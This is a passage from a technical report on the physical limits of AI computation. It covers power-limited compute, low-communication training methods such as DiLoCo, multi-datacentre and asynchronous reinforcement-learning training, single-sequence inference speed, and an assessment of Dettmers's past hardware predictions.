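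Total computation is efficiency multiplied by power and time, so a developer can get more computation by using more power even if efficiency stays fixed. At the H100's peak efficiency, one gigawatt provides about 10²⁸ FLOP in three months, and ten gigawatts provide about 10²⁹, counting only the power used by the chips. At the limit that Ho and colleagues estimate for conventional chips, one gigawatt would provide about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP in the same time.

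Ho and colleagues point out that an efficiency limit sets a minimum price for computation. Running an H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of the chip's price, so efficiency hardly affects budgets yet. If chips became very cheap, electricity would be the main expense. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP would use about $20 billion of electricity at the H100's efficiency but only about $100 million at the conventional limit. At that limit, even a mind that needed Dettmers's 10²¹ FLOP/s would draw about 3.4 megawatts and cost about $340 an hour to power.

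Forethought estimates that supplying more power to AI chips could allow some 300,000 times as much computation without any gain in efficiency. The chips used about 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity when the estimate was published, and their share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could also raise total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Forethought deliberately leaves out human constraints, such as who would pay for the solar panels or permit them.

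Extra power helps some kinds of work more than others. A provider can run a million copies of a finished model in a thousand separate buildings, because the copies hardly need to communicate. But a training run spread over the same buildings has to exchange gradients between them, and the usual methods require this at every step.

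## Whether training can be done with less communication

In data parallelism, computers training a network together exchange gradients at every step. Dettmers assumed in 2015 that they had to, but developers can choose an algorithm that exchanges less. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) traces this idea to local SGD, which Stich published in 2019. In local SGD, each processor trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the processors average their parameters. Google DeepMind developed this into DiLoCo (distributed low-communication), which several of the largest training runs over the internet have used.

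### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, divided the chips into groups, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every group starts from the same copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy on its own share of the data for $H$ steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The result is its accumulated change.
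4. The groups average their accumulated changes.
5. An *outer optimizer* applies the average to the starting parameters, and all groups continue from the result.

With $M$ groups, starting parameters $\theta$ and parameters $\theta_m$ in group $m$ after $H$ steps, the average change is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta - \theta_m)$$

Suppose a parameter starts at 1.00 and ends at 0.90 in one group and 0.94 in another. The average drop is 0.08, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, adding part of the movement from earlier rounds. If the parameter has been falling for several rounds, momentum pushes it further down.

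The accumulated change contains as many numbers as a single gradient, however many steps it covers. For example, a model with 10 billion parameters might train for 100,000 steps of 0.8 seconds each, with links of 1 Gbit/s between the groups. In each exchange, each group receives about two numbers per parameter, or 40 gigabytes at two bytes per number, which takes 320 seconds.

| | Exchange every step | Exchange every 500 steps |
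|---|---|---|
| Number of exchanges | 100,000 | 200 |
| Data each group receives | 4,000 TB | 8 TB |
| Time spent on exchanges | 370 days | 18 hours |
| Time spent on computation | 22 hours | 22 hours |

On a 400 Gbit/s data-centre connection, an exchange would take only 0.8 seconds. DiLoCo therefore matters most where links are slow.

### What rarer exchanges cost

Groups that train separately end up with increasingly different models, and averaging several good models doesn't necessarily produce a good one. In 2023 Douillard and colleagues tested this on models of up to 400 million parameters, which were small even then. The table shows their main result, for a model with 150 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

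| Method | Computation | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
| Batch eight times larger, exchange every step | 8 | 1 | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight groups, exchange every 500 steps | 8 | 1 | 15.02 |
| Eight times as many steps | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than ordinary data parallelism with a five-hundredth of the communication. Using the same computation for more sequential steps produced an even better model but took eight times as long. Going from eight groups to 64 used eight times as much computation but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

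*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on larger models, with an exchange every 30 steps. This time the total training data stayed the same regardless of how many groups shared it. The table shows how much higher or lower the final loss (prediction error) was than with ordinary data parallelism.

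| Parameters | 1 group | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, which is encouraging for using DiLoCo on frontier models. The trend is less clear above 2.4 billion parameters, where the penalty for four groups stopped shrinking. This may be partly because Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for the two largest models instead of tuning them.

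These differences in loss matter more than the percentages suggest, because loss falls very slowly as models grow. According to the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted, making up for a 1.1 percent higher loss requires a model 12 percent larger and about 26 percent more computation. The outer optimizer also improves training with a single group, so a developer with one big cluster could use it too. Compared with a single group that uses it, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that splitting a run into eight groups is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.5 in computation. If every further eightfold increase in groups had the same effect, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computation as one, though this extrapolates far beyond eight groups.

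DiLoCo also works well with larger batches, an advantage that may matter more for very large runs. At 10 billion parameters, the fitted formulas give a best batch size about 4.6 times larger for DiLoCo with four groups than for ordinary data parallelism, which reduces the number of training steps by the same factor. Each group then handles about as much data per step as a whole ordinary run would.

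The remaining steps still have to run one after another, so DiLoCo doesn't remove the latency wall. But the largest possible run grows with the square of the batch size, so a batch 4.6 times larger would raise the limit about 21-fold. It is unknown whether the advantage holds for much larger models, because the experiments stop at 10 billion parameters, while Llama 4 Behemoth has about two trillion.

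### Sending pieces and not waiting

The original method reduces total traffic but not peak traffic, because each exchange still sends the whole model at once while the chips wait. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) summarizes later variants, which reduce peak traffic, waiting time, the size of the updates or the damage from failures.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) made three changes to DiLoCo in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*. The groups exchange a few layers at a time, keep training while the data travels, and send each number in 4 bits. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model in two groups on 25 billion tokens, exchanging each layer every 100 steps. The groups exchanged 1.1 terabytes and reached a loss of 2.66, compared with 441 terabytes and a loss of 2.67 for ordinary data parallelism. The researchers calculated that training over a 1 Gbit/s link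 would take 0.88 hours instead of 109.

Most test scores were also close. With ten times more data, the streaming model scored slightly higher on two tests of common sense and 2.3 points lower on a set of easy science questions. The updates arrive late, but in a separate experiment a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2 percent.

Larger models don't necessarily need faster links under this scheme. Training them involves sending more data, but each step also takes longer, which leaves more time to send it. In the researchers' simulation, links of 1 to 5 Gbit/s were enough to keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time for models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters.

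Even so, one slow or broken group can hold up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a method that lets each group run at its own pace. The groups send pieces of the model to a central program, which merges whatever has arrived and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. In a simulation of such a cluster, eight decoupled groups spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary data parallelism that could carry on with the remaining chips after a failure.

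*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the method, compares the 88 percent with 27 percent, the result for a system that can't continue without the broken chips. Comparing the 88 percent with the 58 percent is fairer.

The failures were simulated, and the real experiments used about a thousand chips. A model with 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8 on text tests when trained with eight groups and 70.1 with data parallelism. Google DeepMind also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional exchanges.

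*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes a different way to avoid waiting, in which groups mix their parameters with one another's and reach only approximate agreement. Its experiments use models with up to about a billion parameters.

### Compressed updates over the internet

In a much larger test, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet links. Groups of at least eight B200 GPUs could join and leave the training freely, and they exchanged heavily compressed updates every 30 steps.

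The compression works on blocks of 4,096 numbers. In each block, a group sends only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This takes 896 bits, compared with 131,072 for the full block at 32 bits per number, a 146-fold reduction. A group's upload for the whole model shrinks from 288 gigabytes to about 2.

Douillard and colleagues found in 2025 that dropping most of the numbers in an update made the model clearly worse. In Covenant's method, each group stores the numbers it doesn't send, reduces them by 5 percent and adds them to its next update, so small changes in the same direction eventually add up to one large enough to send.

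One drawback is that each group has to download every other group's update separately. With a thousand groups and 2 gigabytes per update, each group would download about 2 terabytes per exchange.

| Model | Trained over | Tokens (trillion) | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion parameters | Internet | 1.0 | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Consilience, 40 billion | Internet | 1.2 | 24.2 | 63.7 |
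| Covenant-72B | Internet | 1.1 | 67.1 | 80.6 |
| K2, 65 billion | One cluster | 1.4 | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 2.0 | 65.6 | 84.3 |

MMLU consists of exam questions with four possible answers, so Consilience did no better than guessing. Covenant-72B scored higher than both cluster-trained models on MMLU and lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Lidin and colleagues think the differences come mainly from the training data and other choices unrelated to the network. If so, the compression could also have lowered Covenant-72B's scores, with better data making up for it. Still, the comparison shows that training over the internet can produce a model about as good as a 70-billion-parameter model from an earlier generation.

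0G Labs (2026), a company that sells decentralized computing, disputes Covenant's claim to the record. It says it trained a model with 107 billion parameters over 1 Gbit/s connections in July 2025. In March 2026 it began retraining the model in public.

Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI thinks the methods for reducing communication could support much larger runs. INTELLECT-1's groups of chips trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges that took 7 minutes, and streaming the data while training continues could avoid most of that waiting. But developers have hardly tested these methods together.

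Epoch AI considers finding enough chips a bigger obstacle. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have delivered about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much funding as Bitcoin's could reach about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Traffic that can't wait

DiLoCo reduces only the traffic between copies of the model. Tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism still move data within each training step, because each layer needs the results of the one before it. Each group of chips therefore has to hold a whole copy of the model and needs fast links between those chips. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simple calculation, the bandwidth limit came from tensor parallelism, so less frequent exchanges between groups wouldn't directly raise it.

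Sparse models, or mixtures of experts, add traffic in both places. Inside a group, the extra traffic comes from sending tokens to their experts. A team led by Percy Liang at Stanford faced this when it began training Marin, a sparse model with 535 billion parameters, in August 2026. According to *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), an article on the Chinese business-news site Huxiu, the team wrote its own software for expert parallelism because its tools had no mature version for NVIDIA chips. The model trains on 11 of NVIDIA's 72-chip racks, and overcrowded experts skip about 3 percent of tokens to keep the load manageable.

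Between groups, a sparse model has more to send for the arithmetic it does. Charles and colleagues simulated the bandwidth that keeps chips computing 95 percent of the time:

| Model | Exchange every step (Gbit/s) | Every 100 steps | Every 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 10 billion parameters | 222 | 23 | 9 |
| Llama 3 405B, dense | 324 | 34 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3, sparse, 671 billion | 687 | 72 | 28 |

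DeepSeek-V3 needs about twice as much bandwidth as Llama 3 405B because the groups of chips have to exchange changes to all 671 billion of its parameters, even though each token uses only 37 billion. In this simulation, exchanging changes a hundred times less often cuts the bandwidth only about tenfold. This is because chips using plain DiLoCo wait through most of each exchange, whereas ordinary data parallelism can send gradients while the backward pass is still running.

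Sparse models also present a subtler problem. Developers train them to spread tokens evenly over the experts, but separate groups can only balance their own share of the data. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team called it potentially surprising that its sparse models still matched those trained the ordinary way. The largest used 3.8 billion parameters per token, about a tenth as many as DeepSeek-V3.

Some developers split a single copy of a model across machines connected over the internet. Pluralis Research, a company that works on decentralized training, gives different layers to different machines and compresses the data passed between them up to 100-fold. It has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way.

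### Training across several data centres

A company that can lay its own fibre between sites may not need to exchange data less often. Light in fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. That is much longer than the 9 microseconds a matrix multiplication takes, but data parallelism between sites needs only one exchange per step, and a step takes seconds.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a power plant with spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometre fibre network connects the sites. The run would train a sparse model with 72 trillion parameters in 100 days, using 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

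At two bytes per parameter, each exchange sends 144 terabytes between neighbouring sites. Over a connection of 6 million Gbit/s, that takes about 190 milliseconds, and the distance adds 24 milliseconds. A step takes 4.8 seconds, so exchanging gradients at every step would lengthen the run by less than 5 percent even if the chips sat idle during each exchange. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the network at $410 million, compared with about $150 billion for the chips and their racks.

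This run exceeds 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the size at which three-month runs become inefficient according to Epoch AI's other calculation. The plan avoids that limit partly by treating communication inside each site as a solved problem. It also assumes a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, a figure extrapolated from published results on the critical batch size. If the largest useful batch were the 63 million tokens that DeepSeek-V3 used, the run would need 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each. Adding a 0.22-second exchange to each step could then lengthen training by about 80 percent.

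DiLoCo would help in that case or on a cheaper network. If the sites exchanged updates every 100 steps and spread the traffic over the 480 seconds in between, 2,400 Gbit/s would be enough. MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, carries up to 200,000 Gbit/s. It is still unclear whether a model of that size trained this way would be as good.

Developers have started with shorter distances. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft plans a network for training across distant regions. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large sites as long as they can get enough power for them, because each extra site adds permits, engineering work and parts that can fail.

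### Reinforcement learning

The methods above concern pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now use much of their computation for the reinforcement learning that follows. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and an update to the model makes the better attempts more likely.

The attempts are independent, so the machines that generate them hardly need to communicate with each other. Each machine needs a copy of the current model and sends back text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, while a new version of a 32-billion-parameter model is 64 gigabytes and takes about eight and a half minutes to send over a 1 Gbit/s link.

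In *asynchronous* reinforcement learning, machines keep generating attempts with a model that is often two to five updates old instead of waiting for the new version. The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, with attempts from more than 800 machines. According to Epoch AI, the machines that generated attempts did four times as much computation as those that updated the model. Only the machines doing the updates have to exchange gradients.

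Part of that ratio came from INTELLECT-2 discarding any group of attempts that all scored the same, since such a group gave the model nothing to learn from. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster, so the method has not yet been used over the internet at that scale.

Reinforcement learning also has steps that must wait for earlier ones. Attempts from a very old version of the model are a poor guide to how the current one should change, so training can't make many updates without new attempts. Adding machines produces more attempts at once but doesn't make any single attempt faster, so if a problem takes the model an hour to work through, the first score still arrives after an hour.

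## How fast a single model can run

A provider can raise a model's total output by adding machines, because each machine can serve different users. Getting one answer sooner is harder, because a language model writes one token at a time and can't start on the next until it has the previous one. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt explains the difference in his 2022 essay *How fast can we perform a forward pass*. If a cluster runs 1,000 forward passes at once and each takes a second, a single sequence still advances by only one token a second.

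Serving more users at once can raise a system's total output while slowing the output each user gets. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculated how fast 128 chips with half a B200's memory bandwidth could run Llama 3.1 405B. With a single user, the chips would generate 776 tokens per second. With as many users as their memory has room for, roughly 12,000, they would generate 337,000 tokens per second in total, but only 28 for each user.

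### Reading the model for every token

For every token, a chip has to reread the model's active parameters (the ones it uses for that token) from memory, because its core can't store billions of numbers. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a model with 7 billion parameters, which take up 14 gigabytes. An A100 needs about 7 milliseconds to read them, so one user gets at most about 145 tokens per second, although the chip's arithmetic speed would allow more than 10,000.

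Tensor parallelism lets several chips share the work of reading the model's weights, but they then have to exchange partial results in every layer. For a single sequence these messages are small, so the time they take is almost entirely latency.

Let $S$ be the size of the active parameters in bytes, $R$ the rate at which one chip reads its memory, and $n$ the number of chips. If the model has $L$ layers with $k$ exchanges each, and an exchange takes a time $\tau$, then the time per token is about

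$$t = \frac{S}{nR} + Lk\tau$$

Suppose a model has 100 gigabytes of active parameters and 100 layers. Each chip reads 8 TB/s, as a B200 does, and each layer needs two exchanges of 5 microseconds each.

| Chips | Reading (milliseconds) | Exchanges (milliseconds) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5 | 0 | 80 |
| 8 | 1.56 | 1 | 390 |
| 64 | 0.20 | 1 | 840 |
| 512 | 0.02 | 1 | 980 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |

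Going from 8 chips to 64 makes the model only about twice as fast. Using all 64 chips for one copy also generates far fewer tokens in total than running a separate copy on each chip, which would generate 5,120 tokens per second.

### What sets the ceiling

The ceiling of 1,000 tokens per second is $1/(Lk\tau)$, where $L$ is the number of layers, $k$ is the number of exchanges per layer and $\tau$ is the delay of each exchange. Memory bandwidth and the size of the parameters only determine how many chips it takes to approach that ceiling.

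A different network design can therefore raise the ceiling on speed. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) counts four exchanges between chips per layer for an ordinary transformer running on many chips. Google's PaLM models run the two halves of each layer in parallel, which can reduce the number to two.

The illustration is optimistic in assuming that an exchange takes 5 microseconds however many chips take part. In Erdil's simple model, the delay grows with the square root of the number of chips, so an exchange among $n$ chips takes about $2(\sqrt{n}-1)$ microseconds. With that delay, the AI model in the illustration runs fastest on about 16 chips, at 505 tokens per second. On 64 chips it runs at about 330 tokens per second, slower than on eight.

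Dettmers's claim that a bigger machine can do less is correct here. For a single sequence there is a best number of chips, and it can be quite small. Erdil's simple model puts it at 26 H100s for Llama 3 70B, with a top speed of 234 tokens per second. (Engineers can arrange the exchanges as a tree once the number of chips is large, and the delay then grows more slowly.)

Latency explains why providers don't speed up models in the way Steinhardt's formulas suggest. He calculated that a cluster could run a model four times as fast by using eight times as many chips at half the utilization, and that the owner could keep doing this until latency became the limit. Erdil found that latency becomes the limit early. In his model, halving the delay of each exchange makes a large model about 1.6 times faster, while doubling the memory bandwidth makes it only about 1.26 times faster.

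Erdil also derived a rule of thumb that the time per token grows with the square root of a model's parameter count. Starting from 400 tokens per second for a model with 8 billion parameters, the rule gives 135 for 70 billion and 56 for 405 billion. These speeds roughly matched the fastest services on NVIDIA hardware at the time.

*FLINT* (2026), which proposes giving chips large flash memories so that a model fits on fewer chips, breaks down the time per token for models spread over many chips. With one to four users, communication and waiting take up 52 to 85 percent of that time, and arithmetic takes less than 2 percent. Most of the waiting happens because some experts get more tokens than others.

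Davies and colleagues calculated that memory four times as fast would make Llama 3.1 405B about three times as fast, at 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second, but only if the chips can exchange data in about a microsecond. They thought that going beyond 10,000 tokens per second would take smaller models, shorter contexts or better algorithms. Longer contexts slow the model because it also has to read stored results for the text so far, which take up almost 16 gigabytes for Llama 3.1 405B after 64,000 tokens.

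### Ways to raise it

*Speculative decoding* produces several tokens in one pass through the large model. A small, fast model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. The check takes hardly longer than producing one token, because the chips read the parameters once either way and have enough idle arithmetic capacity to check the extra tokens.

If the small model assigns a token probability $q$ and the large model assigns it probability $p$, the program accepts the token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining proposals and replaces the rejected token with one drawn from a corrected distribution. The finished text follows exactly the same probability distribution as text from the large model alone, so quality does not drop.

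If each proposal has a chance $\alpha$ of acceptance and the small model proposes $\gamma$ tokens at a time, one round yields on average

$$\frac{1-\alpha^\gamma}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70 to 90 percent between larger and smaller Llama models. At 80 percent, four proposals yield 2.95 tokens. Take the 64 chips in the illustration, which need 1.2 milliseconds per pass, and a small model that needs 0.1 milliseconds per token. A round takes 1.6 milliseconds, so the speed rises from 840 tokens per second to about 1,850.

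A round yields at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ tokens on average, however many the small model proposes. At an acceptance rate of 80 percent, that is five tokens, so the method raises the ceiling in the illustration from 1,000 to at most 5,000. It helps most with predictable text. When the small model predicts the next tokens poorly, the large model produces only about one token per pass.

On-chip memory makes reading the parameters much faster. Cerebras's wafers and the Groq chips that NVIDIA now sells keep all the parameters in memory on the same silicon as the cores. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a rack of 256 Groq chips reads 40,000 TB/s in total, and a message between two chips takes 350 nanoseconds. Each chip can read its entire memory in about 3 microseconds, so reading the parameters hardly limits the speed.

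The drawback is capacity, since a Groq chip holds only about 500 megabytes. At one byte per parameter, a model with 31 billion parameters needs about 62 chips, and one with a trillion needs about 2,000. Cerebras reported running Llama 3.1 405B at 969 tokens per second with 16-bit parameters, which would fill about 19 of its wafers.

A smaller model is faster on any hardware, but usually less capable. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a lightweight programming model, generates over 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, according to the newsletter article *Cerebras*. The investment firm Activant Capital puts Spark's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, at about 56 percent. The full-sized GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 72 percent.

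*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, lists more radical options. Developers could merge several layers into one wide layer, build a finished model's parameters permanently into a chip, or design a programming language that expresses programs in fewer tokens. Branwen wouldn't be surprised if all of these together cut the time to write a program from 1.5 seconds to 10 milliseconds. This is a guess, because nobody has combined these methods, and several of them would change the model enough to affect its quality.

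### Measured speeds

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and services, measured all the speeds in the table. The 2025 results come from a Cerebras press release, the Kimi K2.6 result from *Cerebras Systems Unveils Groundbreaking AI Performance Benchmark* (Miller, 2026), and the Gemma 4 result from Tom's Hardware.

| Date | Model | Parameters | Hardware | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
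| May 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | Eight NVIDIA B200s | 1,038 |
| May 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | Cerebras | 2,522 |
| May 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | Cerebras | 981 |
| August 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | NVIDIA's Groq rack | 3,431 |

The Gemma result is hard to compare with other services' results. NVIDIA provided a private test system that handled one request at a time, while the next-fastest service, at 870 tokens per second, was also serving other customers. On stage, NVIDIA showed 10,996 tokens per second for the same model but described that number as self-reported.

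Customers usually get much lower speeds. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* lists 78 tokens per second for DeepSeek's largest model in August 2026. That month Er (2026), who works for Cerebras, announced speeds of up to 750 tokens per second for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware, initially for selected customers, in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*. She puts this at 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Fable 5, which implies about 68 tokens per second for that model.

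People read and write more slowly. Steinhardt estimates that a person takes about 250 milliseconds to read a word, or four words per second. Erdil, in the comments on his earlier post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, says that a quick typist writes perhaps one word per second, and counts 50 tokens as about 20 words. By that conversion, DeepSeek's 78 tokens per second are about 31 words per second, roughly eight times a person's reading speed.

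Erdil warned in that post against concluding that AI thinks faster than people. A GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second, but a matrix multiplication that uses the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds, and a large model needs about 200 of these in a row for each token. These figures gave an estimate of 50 tokens per second, which large models have since exceeded many times over.

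His warning about the comparison still applies, because a word of output isn't a unit of thought. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning to reach a conclusion that a person sees at once. But the measured speeds leave a lot of room for this extra reasoning. At 78 tokens per second, a model can generate 78 tokens in the time a quick typist writes one word, and at 750 tokens per second it can generate 750.

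### Problems that need many steps in a row

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress on many important problems requires more sequential computation, and that more parallel computation can't replace it.

They illustrate this with Sudoku. A solver can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on the others, so the solver needs a long chain of deductions. A hundred easy puzzles may take as much computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

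Formally, a problem is parallel if a network can solve it with width that grows no faster than some power of the input's size $N$, and depth that grows no faster than some power of $\log N$. For an input of a million items, $\log_2 N$ is about 20, so if the depth grows with the square of the logarithm, 400 layers might be enough. Liu and colleagues call a problem *inherently serial* if no such network exists.

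Rule 110 is a clear example of a computation that is hard to shortcut. It is a set of eight simple rules that determine the next row of on-or-off cells from the present one. It can imitate any computer program, so a general shortcut to the millionth row would also be a shortcut for every program. Simulating colliding particles is similar, because billiard balls can in principle be arranged to work as a computer.

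Nobody has proved that inherently serial problems exist, but most experts believe they do, much as they believe that some puzzles are harder to solve than to check. Liu and colleagues add mathematical questions and sequential decisions to their list, partly as a hypothesis.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long its input is. Earlier researchers had proved that a single pass through such a network, at limited numerical precision, can solve only problems that a constant-depth circuit can solve. Wider layers don't help much, because making up for missing depth can take exponentially more width. If the experts are right about serial problems, no transformer of practical size can solve them in general in a single pass.

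A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but it can carry out longer computations by writing out intermediate steps. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so later passes can build on earlier results. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning goes through a million layers in sequence. The fixed depth therefore limits only what the model can work out before it writes anything.

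Diffusion models refine a whole answer over many rounds, which could be faster than writing it token by token. But Liu and colleagues prove that if the underlying network has constant depth, even an unlimited number of rounds doesn't let the model solve inherently serial problems.

The theory covers the worst case. In practice, most instances of a serial problem may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer is often good enough. For problems where the amount of computation grows exponentially, that amount is a bigger obstacle than having to do the steps in order.

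When a problem needs a long chain of steps, the speed of a single sequence determines how long it takes. A million steps at one token each take about 3.6 hours at 78 tokens per second and about 20 minutes at 840. If the steps are simple enough to program, the model can write a program that an ordinary processor runs through a million steps in about a millisecond, so the slow chains are those where each step takes judgement.

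Hardware can also slow training. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) explores networks that carry information from step to step instead of processing a whole text at once. These networks may suit long tasks such as repeatedly fixing a program, but current hardware is close to the worst possible for training them, because the training is also sequential and most of the time goes to waiting for data from memory.

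Human brains also have to take steps in order, so none of this puts machines at a disadvantage to people. Dettmers's formula for the brain has 200 time steps a second. A model with 100 layers that generates 80 tokens a second goes through 8,000 layers a second. A time step in the brain and a layer may not achieve the same amount, but each time step would have to achieve 40 times as much as a layer for the brain to keep up.

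### What copies can add

Developers can also run many copies of a model at once. This works well when a job has independent parts, such as testing a thousand chemicals or checking a thousand files for errors. If a tenth of the job is a chain of steps that only one copy can work on, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a factor of ten.

Copies can also attempt the same problem and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, then at least one of ten succeeds with a probability of

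$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

and 44 attempts bring this to 99 percent. Branwen suggests running ten fast copies with another to pick the winner, which he thinks could match a model about ten times larger. He also points out the weakness of the method, which is that copies of one model tend to repeat each other's ideas.

That weakness can be severe. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each problem in one half of a set and no chance on the other half. A single attempt still succeeds 10 percent of the time on average, but at least one of ten attempts succeeds only 45 percent of the time, and more attempts can never raise that above 50 percent. Something also has to recognize the right answer. A program can test whether code runs, but choosing the best of ten business plans may be as hard as writing a good one. Running extra copies also doesn't make any single attempt faster.

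### Slow is different from incapable

Chess programs could find strong moves before ordinary computers were fast enough to find them in a timed game. In the discussion of his post, Erdil recalls that in 1997 a chess program on an ordinary computer could play at the level of the best humans if it had orders of magnitude more time per move. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to play at that level at tournament pace.

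A ceiling on sequential speed rules out general AI only if it is lower than useful human speed, which depends on the task. A proof that takes a mathematician a year instead of a month is still useful, whereas a driver has to notice a red light in far less than a minute. If a machine has to respond to an event in 300 milliseconds, about as fast as a person, it can generate 24 tokens at 80 tokens per second, or about 250 at 840 tokens per second. A faster model can therefore think further before a deadline, which makes it more capable at tasks that have one.

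Latency is a real concern if general AI needs an enormous dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, because the maximum speed could then fall to human speed. By Erdil's square-root rule, a model with 10¹⁴ parameters, about the low estimate for the number of synapses in a brain, would generate about 3.6 tokens per second on H100s. A model with 10¹⁵ parameters would generate about 1.1, which is too slow for conversation but not for research. The rule is untested at this size, and a mixture of experts would be much faster because it reads only a small share of its parameters for each token.

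For models of present sizes, the ceiling limits how far machines can outpace people. Steinhardt studied the speed of a forward pass because future AI systems may do research and development, and their speed would affect how fast AI improves itself. Reasoning through 10 million tokens takes about 36 hours at 78 tokens per second, 3.3 hours at 840 and 17 minutes at 10,000. Faster reasoning would shorten the pauses between experiments, but it would not shorten a three-month training run needed to test an idea.

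## How the predictions of a hardware limit have fared

Dettmers gave dates for several of his hardware claims, and some of those dates had passed by December 2026. The table lists each claim and the measurement that decides it.

| Claim | Made in | Can be judged by | What decides it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips reach their physical limits within a couple of years | 2020 | about 2022 | Speed of later chips | Failed |
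| Models then hardly improve | 2020 | about 2022 | Test scores | Failed |
| Hardware improves at most another 100-fold | 2020 | early 2030s | Chip speed in one number format | Standing |
| Google's Gemini might mark a plateau | 2025 | 2026 | Test scores | Failed |
| Scaling has one or two years left | 2025 | December 2027 | Size of the largest training runs | Not yet testable |
| Rack-level gains run out in 2026 or 2027 | 2025 | about 2029 | Output per chip in larger racks | Not yet testable |

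### The limits expected by 2022

In August 2020, tim_dettmers wrote on LessWrong that chips would soon reach several physical limits and that "our models will not improve much further". Neither prediction came true on schedule. NVIDIA's chips kept getting faster after 2022, and few people would deny that language models have improved a great deal since GPT-3, the best-known model of 2020.

His estimate that hardware could improve about another 100-fold has held up better. NVIDIA's Rubin does 16-bit arithmetic about 13 times as fast as the A100, the leading chip of 2020, and reads its memory about 14 times as fast. Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic is 112 times as fast as the A100's 16-bit arithmetic, but it is less precise, so the two aren't directly comparable. If the speed of 16-bit arithmetic keeps doubling every 1.8 years, it will pass 100 times the A100's in about 2031.

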